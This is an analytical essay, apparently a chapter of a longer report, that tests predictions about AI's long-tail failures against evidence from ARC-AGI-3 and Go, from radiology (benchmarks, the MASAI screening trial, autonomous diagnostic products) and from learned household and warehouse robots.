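*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best general model at the benchmark's launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Such low scores were partly due to memory limits, so they didn't show that the models couldn't cope with anything new. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled in July when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it as the game went on. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

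ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on games that the organisers keep private. That run cost $26,000 and used the organisers' standard software, which lets a model save notes and carry them forward. The same model scored 99.9% with software fitted to OpenAI's own interface, according to an EconoTimes report of October 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with a similar set-up. The winner of a separate competition for systems that run offline scored 72.56%.

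This is a very fast improvement on games chosen to be new to the player. The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% also shows that a score depends on both the model and its surrounding software. Even 100% leaves room for rare failures. If it covered all 55 games in the organisers' semi-private set, the rule of three would put the failure rate on similar games below about one in 18. Nobody designed those games to exploit a particular model's habits, whereas the ring exploits KataGo's.

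### Which claims held for games?

The barrier claim was wrong about Go and chess, where programs became better than every human under normal match conditions. It now looks weak for small unfamiliar games too. The delay claim was less accurate for Go than for driving, because strong Go programs arrived years before most people expected them.

The claim that learned systems need outside help held for the strongest Go programs, which still depend on hand-written search. This help is much easier to provide than Waymo's remote assistants and maps, because the rules of Go fit on a page and a computer can apply them without mistakes. General models don't need hand-written rules for each new game, but they need software that manages their memory.

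The residual-failure claim succeeds most clearly here. KataGo had practised more than any person could in a lifetime, yet it lost whole games in positions that an amateur can learn to handle in minutes. Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in less tidy settings than Go. That seems likely where attackers can run a copy of the system and try as often as they like, as they could with KataGo. A company that keeps its system private, limits the number of attempts and watches for repeated failures makes such weaknesses much harder to find. Secrecy isn't a complete defence, however, because the original adversary beat Leela Zero in 6% of games without having trained against it.

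## Did rare findings keep AI from replacing radiologists?

In November 2016, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the same tasks better within five years, or ten at most. The ten-year limit passed in November 2026. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers no pushback from the other speakers on stage.

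Sceptics replied that radiologists see too many rare diseases and unusual patients for a program to learn them all. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, made this case in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* (2019). He cited a catalogue of nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and other things that can appear on a scan, while a typical AI product of the time looked for one or a few. He expected radiologists who used AI to replace those who didn't, but gave no date.

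### Radiologists ten years later

Radiologists in the United States earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Deena Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reported that vacancy rates were at a record high and that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training positions that year. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the US supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over the next 30 years. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated that Britain had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed in 2024, though a professional body has an interest in finding a shortage.

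Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, adds that the San Francisco Bay Area is short 600 imaging technologists. Technologists operate the scanners but don't interpret the images, so the shortage reflects how many scans doctors are ordering rather than how well AI reads them.

An American who started medical school in 2016 would have finished training as a radiologist in about 2025, when hospitals were competing to hire radiologists. Hinton's advice has therefore been bad so far. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he also said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together.

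The correction is reasonable, but it changes the forecast. Anyone who heard that people should stop training radiologists would have taken it as a prediction about jobs. The narrower prediction, that AI would read images better than radiologists by 2026, needs to be checked separately.

### Why good test scores didn't carry over

In the years after Hinton's speech, developers often announced that a network had matched radiologists on a set of images. Three studies from that period found different reasons why such a network could do worse with real patients.

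Two of them used a measure called AUC, which is the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen image from a patient who has the disease as more suspicious than one from a patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) near Washington. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two places but fell to 0.815 on images from Indiana.

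The network had learned to use the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the NIH, and a network could identify an image's hospital more than 99.9% of the time. Rating every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia would have given an AUC of 0.861, without any information about the patient's lungs. When Zech and colleagues chose the training images so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as on X-rays from the original two hospitals. More X-rays from those two hospitals wouldn't have helped, so this failure is closer to the gap Marcus found in 1998 than to a long tail.

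*Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 2020) showed that a good average can hide much worse results for some patients. Its network detected collapsed lungs with an overall AUC of 0.87. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for these patients but 0.77 for those without a drain. The network therefore did better on patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed than on those who most needed someone to notice the problem.

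Patients without a drain aren't rare in an emergency department, but this dataset had too few of them, so they count as edge cases under Koopman's definition. The original labels recorded only whether a lung had collapsed, so to find the weakness, someone had to suspect that drains mattered and then go back through the images to mark which ones showed a drain.

The third study examined a Google network that detected diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes, about as well as specialists did. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, followed nurses who used it at 11 clinics in Thailand. The system rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images, or 21%, because their quality was too low. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly for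 the photograph. After a rejection, the nurse was supposed to refer the patient to a specialist, which could mean a long journey for someone with healthy eyes.

The system rejected one image in five, too many to count as rare cases. Rejecting images it couldn't judge was safe, but it made the system much less useful to the clinics than its test scores suggested. A later Thai trial of Google's system was more encouraging. Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in 2022 that it caught 91% of the sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the retina specialists who checked the same patients.

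### Are rare findings still harder?

A series of contests called CXR-LT directly tests the long-tail problem on chest X-rays. In the third contest, described in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), teams received 142,928 images from a Spanish hospital to train their programs. The programs then had to recognise 30 findings on 1,400 new images that radiologists had labelled. Every team's performance fell as findings became rarer, even though most teams used training methods that give rare findings more weight.

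A second task covered six findings, such as an enlarged thyroid, for which the teams had no labelled examples. The best entry used a network trained on X-rays together with written reports, and compared each image with a written description of the disease.

| Task | Best average precision | Average precision from guessing | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 findings with training examples | 0.59 | about 0.06 | 0.93 |
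| 6 findings without training examples | 0.43 | about 0.17 | 0.81 |

The contest ranked teams by average precision, which is high if the images a program rates as most suspicious really show the finding. The drop from 0.59 to 0.43 understates how much worse the program did on the new findings, because these were more common in their test set, which raises average precision. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also lists entries that were no better than chance, and these scored nearly three times as high on the six new findings as on the 30 familiar ones. The two AUCs give a fairer comparison, and by that measure the program lost a good deal of its ability but was still far better than guessing.

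Even an AUC of 0.93 can be too low to be useful for a rare disease. Suppose a program flags 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it. If one patient in a thousand has the disease, then among 10,000 patients the program flags nine of the ten who have it and 999 who don't, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A radiologist who gets so many false alarms will soon start to ignore the flags.

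Dong and colleagues also changed the test images slightly by making them 10% larger or smaller, shifting them, and adding noise to about half. The winner's average precision fell from 0.59 to 0.53, though the changes in size and position would hardly affect a radiologist's reading.

The contest is limited evidence about the best medical AI. Most entries came from small university teams, the training labels came from reports and contained mistakes, and no radiologists took the test for comparison. All the teams did better on 79 NIH images than on new ones from the Spanish hospital. This seems to contradict Zech and colleagues, but the NIH images may have been unusually clear, because the organisers had selected them for rare findings that radiologists could confirm.

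### General models and difficult diagnoses

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with radiologists on 50 difficult X-ray, CT and MRI cases. Each reader saw the image without the patient's history and had to name one diagnosis, with half a point for a partly correct answer. Four qualified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%. GPT-5 was the best model at 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%. Datta and colleagues argued that earlier claims of expert-level AI had relied on datasets full of common diseases with obvious signs.

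Two months later, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the same cases, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The lab had created the test and kept its images private.

A new version in 2026 had 200 cases and compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists. The best model was nearly as accurate as the radiologists. But the main score also factored in confidence, and on that score the radiologists led 989 to 758, out of a possible 2,000 (The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*). A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero.

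Under these rules, knowing when to abstain can raise a model's score as much as knowing more medicine. Suppose a model answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right. At ten points each, it gains 1,200 and loses 800, for a score of 400. If it had said "I don't know" in half of the cases it got wrong, it would have scored 800 with no more correct diagnoses. Robotaxis also need to recognize when they are unsure, so that they ask for remote help at the right time. The Decoder reports that several models would have scored much better if they had guessed less, and that models built specifically for medicine were among the worst in this respect.

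Models have improved very quickly on these tests. The leading model on the main score, Claude Fable 5, already has a successor, so the remaining gap may be smaller now. The tests also measure difficulty more than rarity. For the first version, Datta and colleagues accepted a case only if both radiologists choosing the cases had seen one of its kind in the previous five years, so a disease that a radiologist sees once in a career would probably not have qualified.

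Two other studies suggest that the models' main weakness is seeing, not medical knowledge. *ABRA* (2026) tested ten general models on operating the kind of software radiologists use to view scans. When the researchers supplied the correct findings, the models marked them properly in 69% to 100% of cases. When the models had to find the abnormalities themselves, the best succeeded in 25% of cases and seven of the ten in 3% or less. In an August 2026 study of chest images, a model's accuracy rose from 27% to 76% when experts described the images to it (AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*). The training text of such models presumably covers many rare diseases that they can't yet recognise on a scan.

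Specialised systems may be further ahead than chatbots. In September 2026 Alibaba published a general medical imaging model in *Science*. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) calls the model the first in the world to reach expert level. If it does as well in hospitals that weren't involved in its development, it will be better evidence for Hinton's "direction" than any chatbot's score.

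### A randomised trial with 106,000 women

The strongest evidence that AI helps with real patients comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about half of 105,934 women to this standard method. For the other half, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts.

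| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader. That means roughly 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, which matches the 44% fall in workload the researchers reported.

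The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which appear between screenings, because they include those that the readers missed. The AI group had 12% fewer, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse, and the limit, set in advance, was 20% more interval cancers. The data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the result was within the limit, though not by much.

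The researchers found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group but only 11 fewer afterwards. Since random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, most of the extra ones would probably have gone unnoticed for more than two years, and some may never have caused harm. The expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should show whether the panel is right. Until then, the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% may overstate the benefit, because it counts every extra tumour as a success.

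At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, and Gommers said the results don't support replacing staff for this reason. It also limits what the trial can show about the long-tail argument, because nobody can tell how many unusual cancers the AI would have missed by itself. The trial was limited to one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, but the gain in detection seems to extend beyond Sweden. In a non-randomised German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it.

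### Which scans can AI read alone?

Mousa counted more than 700 AI programs for radiology that American regulators had cleared by 2025. Nearly all assist a doctor, and the few that work alone handle rare cases mainly by avoiding them.

In April 2018 US regulators authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy in primary care. Its targets, fixed in advance, were to catch 85% of patients with the disease and clear 82.5% of those without it. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Michael Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reported 87.2% and 90.7%. The product is only for adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with retinopathy. It tells the patient either to see an eye specialist or to be tested again in a year, and gives no result if the photograph is too poor. It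 doesn't look for tumours or glaucoma, so a patient with a rare eye disease still needs an ordinary examination.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It writes reports by itself only for chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to radiologists. It therefore doesn't have to identify a rare disease, as long as it detects that something is abnormal.

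This caution leaves most X-rays to radiologists. Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tried the program on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal images but was confident enough to clear only 28% of the normal ones. Because most of these hospital patients had abnormal X-rays, it could have reported on just 7.8% of all the images without a radiologist. The share would be higher in a general practice, where more patients have normal lungs.

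The hospitals' original reports mentioned an abnormality in only about 72% of the abnormal images. Radiologists often leave out old or harmless findings on purpose, so they didn't necessarily miss the other 28%. The gap was much smaller for urgent abnormalities, with 99.8% for the program and 93.5% for the reports. But the sample had only 617 urgent cases, too few to rule out an occasional dangerous miss among the many kinds of rare disease.

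### What else kept radiologists employed?

Rare findings cannot be the only reason AI has not replaced radiologists. If they were, radiologists should have lost much of their work where rare findings matter least, such as in breast screening, where the main task is to look for cancer in standardised images. AI has done well at this task, yet Swedish radiologists still read every mammogram.

Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also advised other doctors, supervised scans, taught and performed procedures. If AI cut reading time by 44%, as in MASAI, it would save these radiologists about 16% of the working day. A 19% increase in their total workload would use up the time saved. Faster and cheaper reading may lead doctors to order more scans, so even very good software might not reduce the number of radiologists.

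Liability and payment matter too. When a radiologist signs a report, the patient knows whom to sue if it is wrong. Mousa describes malpractice policies that cover a diagnosis only if a doctor has reviewed it. The company behind IDx-DR took responsibility for its program's mistakes, and American insurers have a billing code for automated eye examinations. Few other companies have both accepted that responsibility and obtained a billing code for what their program does. A hospital that can't charge for an AI reading, and would have to pay damages if it was wrong, has good reason to keep a doctor involved whatever the program's error rate.

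These causes are hard to separate from rare cases, because regulators and insurers are cautious partly out of fear of rare mistakes. Still, rare cases best explain why the independent products are limited to tasks such as clearing only obviously normal X-rays. Demand and the rest of the job do more to explain why hospitals are still hiring radiologists, since even an AI that read every image perfectly would leave much of their work undone.

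The barrier claim has failed for diabetic eye screening, where a learned system met a standard fixed in advance and went into ordinary use without a doctor reading the images. The claim remains open for the full range of scans, though the 2026 scores make it look weaker than it did a year earlier. The delay claim was right that progress would take longer than Hinton's five years. His ten-year limit was closer to correct for the narrower task of analysing images, but radiologists still scored better on difficult cases when the scoring took confidence into account.

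The claim that AI would help radiologists rather than replace them has held, since every successful product so far either works with a doctor or is limited to a narrow task. There is also good evidence that AI still makes mistakes, although people miss things too. An estimated 20–30% of interval breast cancers were already visible at the previous screening, according to ecancer. Missing collapsed lungs when there is no drain is a more distinctive AI mistake, because a radiologist doesn't need to see the treatment to recognise the disease.

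Doctors' own skills may also decline as they come to rely on AI. The Decoder describes a Polish study of colonoscopies, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. Before they began using AI regularly, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterward, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was observational, so other changes could explain some of the drop. If the same thing happens in radiology, the radiologists hospitals keep to catch rare findings will gradually get worse at catching them.

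## Did the variety of objects and homes defeat learned robots?

Rodney Brooks has more experience with ordinary homes than most robot builders, because a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in them. His January 2018 predictions covered robots as well as driverless cars, and he reviewed them again in July 2026.

| Robot | No earlier than | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
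| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | 2030 | Open |
| A robot that gets around almost any American home: laboratory demonstration | 2026 | Right |
| The same robot as an expensive product | 2030 | Open |
| The same robot as an affordable product | 2035 | Open |
| A robot that gives old people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Open, but very likely right |
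| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door: laboratory demonstration | 2025 | Right |
| The same delivery robot in regular use | 2028 | Open, but very likely right |

As with his driving forecasts, slow progress can't refute any of these. Brooks has again marked the 2028 forecasts as correct eighteen months early, and he now thinks he was too optimistic about the research. The delivery demonstration is the most debatable entry. In 2019 a carmaker and a robot company filmed a humanoid getting out of a van and carrying a parcel to a doorstep. But the forecast required the robot to put the parcel inside the house, and Brooks regards the film as theatre.

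In 2025 Brooks added a broader prediction, which he repeated the following January: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He gave no measure of "pathetic", so the prediction will be hard to score unless the gap is either very large or gone.

The promoters' forecasts were far bolder. In January 2025 Elon Musk was confident that Tesla would have several thousand Optimus humanoids doing useful things by the end of the year. A year later he said that Tesla's factories weren't using them in any material way. Brooks cites the head of another humanoid company who expects to have robots in 10% of American households, about 13 million homes, by 2030. That date hasn't arrived. Musk has also said that Optimus could bring in $30 trillion, but that forecast can't be scored because he gave no year.

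Some people in the industry are more cautious. In December 2025 Kaan Dogrusoz, whose company Weave makes laundry-folding robots, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer. Brooks has a commercial interest too, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and its customers and investors might otherwise choose humanoids.

### How a small mistake grows

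Robots usually learn a chore by imitation. A person guides the robot's arms through the same short activity hundreds of times, and a network learns to predict the next movement from the camera images. Skilled people rarely fumble, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. If the robot grips a towel slightly off the corner, the next image differs slightly from the training images. The next movement is then more likely to be wrong, which makes the following image differ even more.

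Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, and in situations the demonstrator visited, the robot makes a mistake with probability ε per step. If each bad step costs at most one point, then:

expected extra cost ≤ ε × T²

If a robot normally makes one mistake per 1,000 steps, but gets every step wrong after its first mistake, it will average about 5 wrong steps in a 100-step task. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises that average to about 19. A robot that makes mistakes at the same rate but recovers immediately from each one will average 0.1 wrong steps in the shorter task and only 0.2 in the longer one.

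In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell described a remedy called DAgger. The robot attempts the task, an expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the developers add those answers to the training data and train again. After enough rounds, the bound becomes roughly:

expected extra cost ≤ u × ε × T

Here u is the most harm one mistake can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small for a badly gripped towel but may be as large as T for a dropped glass, in which case the corrections don't help.

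The situations that follow a robot's mistake are edge cases in Phil Koopman's sense, because the training data barely cover them. But the robot produces these situations whenever it tries the task, so developers don't have to wait to encounter them, as they do with overturned trailers.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a general robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that learned partly from failed attempts and from moments when a person had to step in. Each recording has labels for its speed, quality and any mistakes. When the robot works, the developers ask for top quality and no mistakes. On a laundry task, adding poorer recordings could make a model without labels worse, while the model with labels kept improving.

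### From Amazon's contests to packing lines

From 2015 to 2017 Amazon held a yearly contest for robots that pick goods from shelves. A team from Berlin won the first by picking 10 of 12 items in 20 minutes. The 2016 winner, from Delft, picked about 100 items an hour, compared with about 400 for a person, and failed about one time in six. In 2017 half of the items were new, and the teams saw those less than an hour before their turn. An Australian team won that year with a robot that could switch between a suction cup and a gripper.

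Suction grippers did much of the picking in these contests and still do in warehouses. Brooks says they have become much better at picking from jumbled piles since 2018, while jointed robot hands have improved very slowly. A soft suction cup adapts to the surface it touches, so the software doesn't have to work out the object's exact shape. Firms that ship goods have helped by choosing plastic bags that suction won't tear. Warehouses have thus reduced the number of hard cases partly by changing the objects, which a robot in a home kitchen can't do.

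Amazon's newer robot Vulcan, which has force sensors, could handle about 75% of the types of items in its warehouses when the company introduced it in May 2025. It passes the rest to people.

Packing is harder than picking because the items, the bags and the nearby machines all vary. Ultra, which makes packing robots, calls this variety the "long tail" and says it defeated older automation. Its robots now pack real orders with a model from Physical Intelligence. Physical Intelligence (2026) shows one of them working a full shift at "96.4% autonomy". If that is a share of time, remote workers were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and one person could in theory look after 27 such robots if no two needed help at once. Judging by the scale of the company's chart, the robots pack between 125 and 175 items an hour.

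Weave's robots fold laundry for customers in a San Francisco laundromat, with remote help. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's recordings in the general model's pretraining data, interventions per load fell by 50% and repeated failures to grasp an item fell by 42%.

These figures come from companies with a commercial interest in them, and one shift that a company chose to film may not be typical. Neither Ultra nor Weave has published the reasons for the interventions. The long-tail argument is right about packing if remote workers mostly deal with items the robot has never encountered, but not if they mostly deal with familiar bags that slipped.

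### Chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

The first tests in homes outside the training data used only a few homes. In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence tested an earlier model in three real homes, where robots put dishes in the sink and tidied things into drawers. Ai and colleagues used four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, with 14 scenarios of three to six instructions each.

Their model often succeeded more than 90% of the time at tasks it had been trained on, and 60–80% of the time at new tasks or familiar tasks on a different robot. It could also follow instructions that contradicted its training data, in which rubbish always went in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the researchers asked for the reverse, earlier models tended to repeat the pattern from training, but the new one mostly did as they asked.

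The robot needed coaching on longer new tasks. It wouldn't have managed to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer if simply asked to, but it could follow a person who said "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato" at the right moments. The researchers then trained a second network on those instructions, and its instructions worked about as well as the person's. Nobody had to record new arm movements. Ai and colleagues admit that their dataset is too large for them to be sure which tasks are new to the model.

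Figure, a Californian company, ran a larger test in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoid robots running its new model, Helix 2.5, to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. The robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a robot got credit for tidying only if it put away all 13 to 15 toys, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. The robots had practised all three chores elsewhere, but the data from that practice included none of the test homes, towels, toys or bedding.

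A robot can score low on a long chore even if it does each part quite well. If it put away each toy with a probability of 96%, without retries, it would clear 14 toys in 56% of its attempts. To clear them 99% of the time, it could fail with only about one toy in 1,400. Figure's robots may therefore fumble far fewer than half of the objects they handle. But Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, is right that Figure's result leaves a large gap between demonstrations and dependable housework. Owners who have to check every bed a robot makes may prefer to make the beds themselves.

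Figure also trained a second network with the same design and the same practice data for the three chores, but without first training it on Index, the company's huge collection of recordings of people doing things. That network succeeded in 9% of trials, and this comparison is more informative than the 56% alone. No chore in the test made up more than 1.9% of Index, so most of the improvement probably came from broad experience of how people move and handle objects. Translation systems benefited from general text in much the same way.

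### What other tests found

Figure and Physical Intelligence tested their own robots. Results are less favorable on benchmarks that compare models on fixed tasks, although these benchmarks mostly use older or smaller models.

*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tested several models on four tasks: cleaning a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts. A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

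| Model | Familiar conditions | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|
| π0, Physical Intelligence's model of 2024 | about 72% | about 60% |
| ACT, trained on demonstrations without broad pretraining | 48% | 5% |
| OpenVLA and RDT-1B | around 13% | 6–7% |

ACT almost stopped working when the objects changed, as critics of learned systems would expect. Pretraining seems to have protected π0 from this, but pretraining alone isn't enough, because OpenVLA and RDT-1B were also pretrained and still did poorly.

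Even for π0, roughly two thirds of the failures with unseen objects would probably have happened in familiar conditions too. It failed about 28% of the time in familiar conditions and about 40% of the time with unseen objects.

*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested robots on tasks outside their training data. In one set of eight such tasks, with 15 attempts at each, the robot succeeded 27% of the time. It put bread on a plate in 73% of attempts and folded a towel in 47%. But four of the tasks involved a number, such as pressing a button or lifting a bowl a given number of times, and it averaged 10% on those. It never added pepper the right number of times. Pepper pots are common objects, and the likely cause is a lack of memory, since a network that receives only the present image can't distinguish the second shake from the third. Newer models have some memory. The one that Ai and colleagues describe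 receives up to six earlier images from each camera and did as well as specialised models on tasks that require remembering.

Longer chores are even harder. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) examined the winner of a 2025 contest with 50 simulated household tasks, from cleaning to cooking. Complete successes were so rare that the study used partial credit as its main measure.

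Practice on the job helps with tasks that a robot can already partly do. In π*0.6 (2025), Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries a task repeatedly and training favours whatever led to success. This more than doubled the number of successes per hour on mixed laundry and espresso making, and cut the failure rate by about half. The company also kept a coffee-making robot running for more than half a day. Cardboard box assembly improved more slowly, and output rose clearly only after a second round of practice.

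Halving the failure rate is a big gain for one round of training, but a robot that fails in one attempt in ten needs between six and seven halvings to reach one failure in 1,000. The failures that remain after each round also tend to be the rarer ones, as Littlewood and Strigini found with hand-written software, so later rounds may achieve less.

### Is touch the missing ingredient?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued that companies such as Figure and Tesla were collecting the wrong data and training their robots to learn the wrong thing. This explanation has little to do with rare cases.

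Brooks thinks the data are wrong because they consist mainly of video. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors in its hairless skin, including around 1,000 at each fingertip, and people also feel the forces in their muscles and tendons. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she dropped and fumbled matches and took four times as long.

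Brooks accepts that large networks transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. But in each case, he says, engineers already knew how to record the signal and prepare it for the network. Telephone engineers, for example, worked out long ago which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has an equivalent way to record, store and play back touch.

His second complaint is that robots learn a policy, a rule that chooses what the arms do next based on what the sensors detect now. He thinks people often follow a plan instead and adjust it by touch.

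The match experiment supports a weaker conclusion than his. Without feeling in her fingertips, the woman took much longer but still lit the match, so touch helped her but wasn't essential. She had learned the skill when she could feel her fingertips, though, and a robot without touch would have to learn it without that help.

Later results count against the strongest version of Brooks's argument. To show how far robots had to go, he had pointed to fifteen challenges by his colleague Benjie Holson, a sort of Olympics for humanoids that included hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Three months later, Physical Intelligence published a "Robot Olympics" post, apparently in reply, and reported that it had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks by fine-tuning its latest model. By April 2026 its newer model could make a peanut butter sandwich and turn a shirt inside out without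 special training for either. These robots had two-fingered grippers, cameras and readings of their own joint positions, but no sense of touch. One separate network chose the next subtask and another could generate a picture of the intended result, which gave the robots something like a plan.

Figure's success in the 30 homes is weaker evidence against Brooks's view than it looks. Holson had already noted that folding towels and T-shirts takes only a simple pinch and a precision of one to three centimetres. Picking up toys and pulling up a duvet probably require similarly little precision. A fairer test would use keys, buttons, matches or a jar with a tight lid.

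Figure has also moved towards his view. In September 2025, its *Project Go-Big* announced that the company's robots had learned to navigate cluttered rooms from human video alone. But *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later model that uses fingertip touch sensors and cameras in the palms, which suggests that Figure doesn't think ordinary video is enough.

### Data, hardware and rare cases

Until recently, scarce data explained much of the trouble learned robots had with varied objects and homes. Language models could train on text already on the internet, but people had to record robot data one movement at a time. The supply is now growing fast. 腾讯科技 reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of human activity every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. Variety seems to matter at least as much as quantity. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied 20% of their robot data, the model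 got much worse at new tasks. Removing a random 20% did far less damage.

The best evidence about hardware comes from comparing a model with human operators. Ai and colleagues had their model fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms that had never been used for laundry, and it succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, with an average of 375 hours of experience on other robots, then tried the same task by remote control and succeeded 80.6% of the time. The operators had handled shirts all their lives and knew what to do with an unusual one, so a lack of rare examples can't explain their failures. The arms, the grippers, the lack of touch feedback and the operators' inexperience with this machine are more likely causes.

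Hardware problems, which more training data won't solve, are an even better explanation for the lack of progress in elder care. Brooks estimates that the danger from a falling humanoid grows with roughly the cube of its weight, so one twice as heavy is about eight times as dangerous. Companies have responded by building lighter robots, but a light robot can't support a person getting out of bed. The usual emergency button doesn't help, because cutting the power to a balancing robot may make it fall on someone.

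Rare cases therefore explain less about household robots than about self-driving cars. A Google car could handle ordinary streets in 2015, and its developers spent much of the next decade on the exceptions. Household robots still often fail at ordinary tasks involving towels and beds. Their developers won't know how long the tail of unusual homes is until the robots can cope with normal ones.

### Scoring the forecasts

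It is still an open question whether the variety of objects and homes is a barrier to general household robots. Learned robots do paid work in warehouses, but on a narrow range of tasks and with people on call. The rise from 9% to 56% makes it harder to argue that unfamiliar homes will stop household robots. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, needed training data from the place where it worked. In homes where it had not been trained, Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much practice data.

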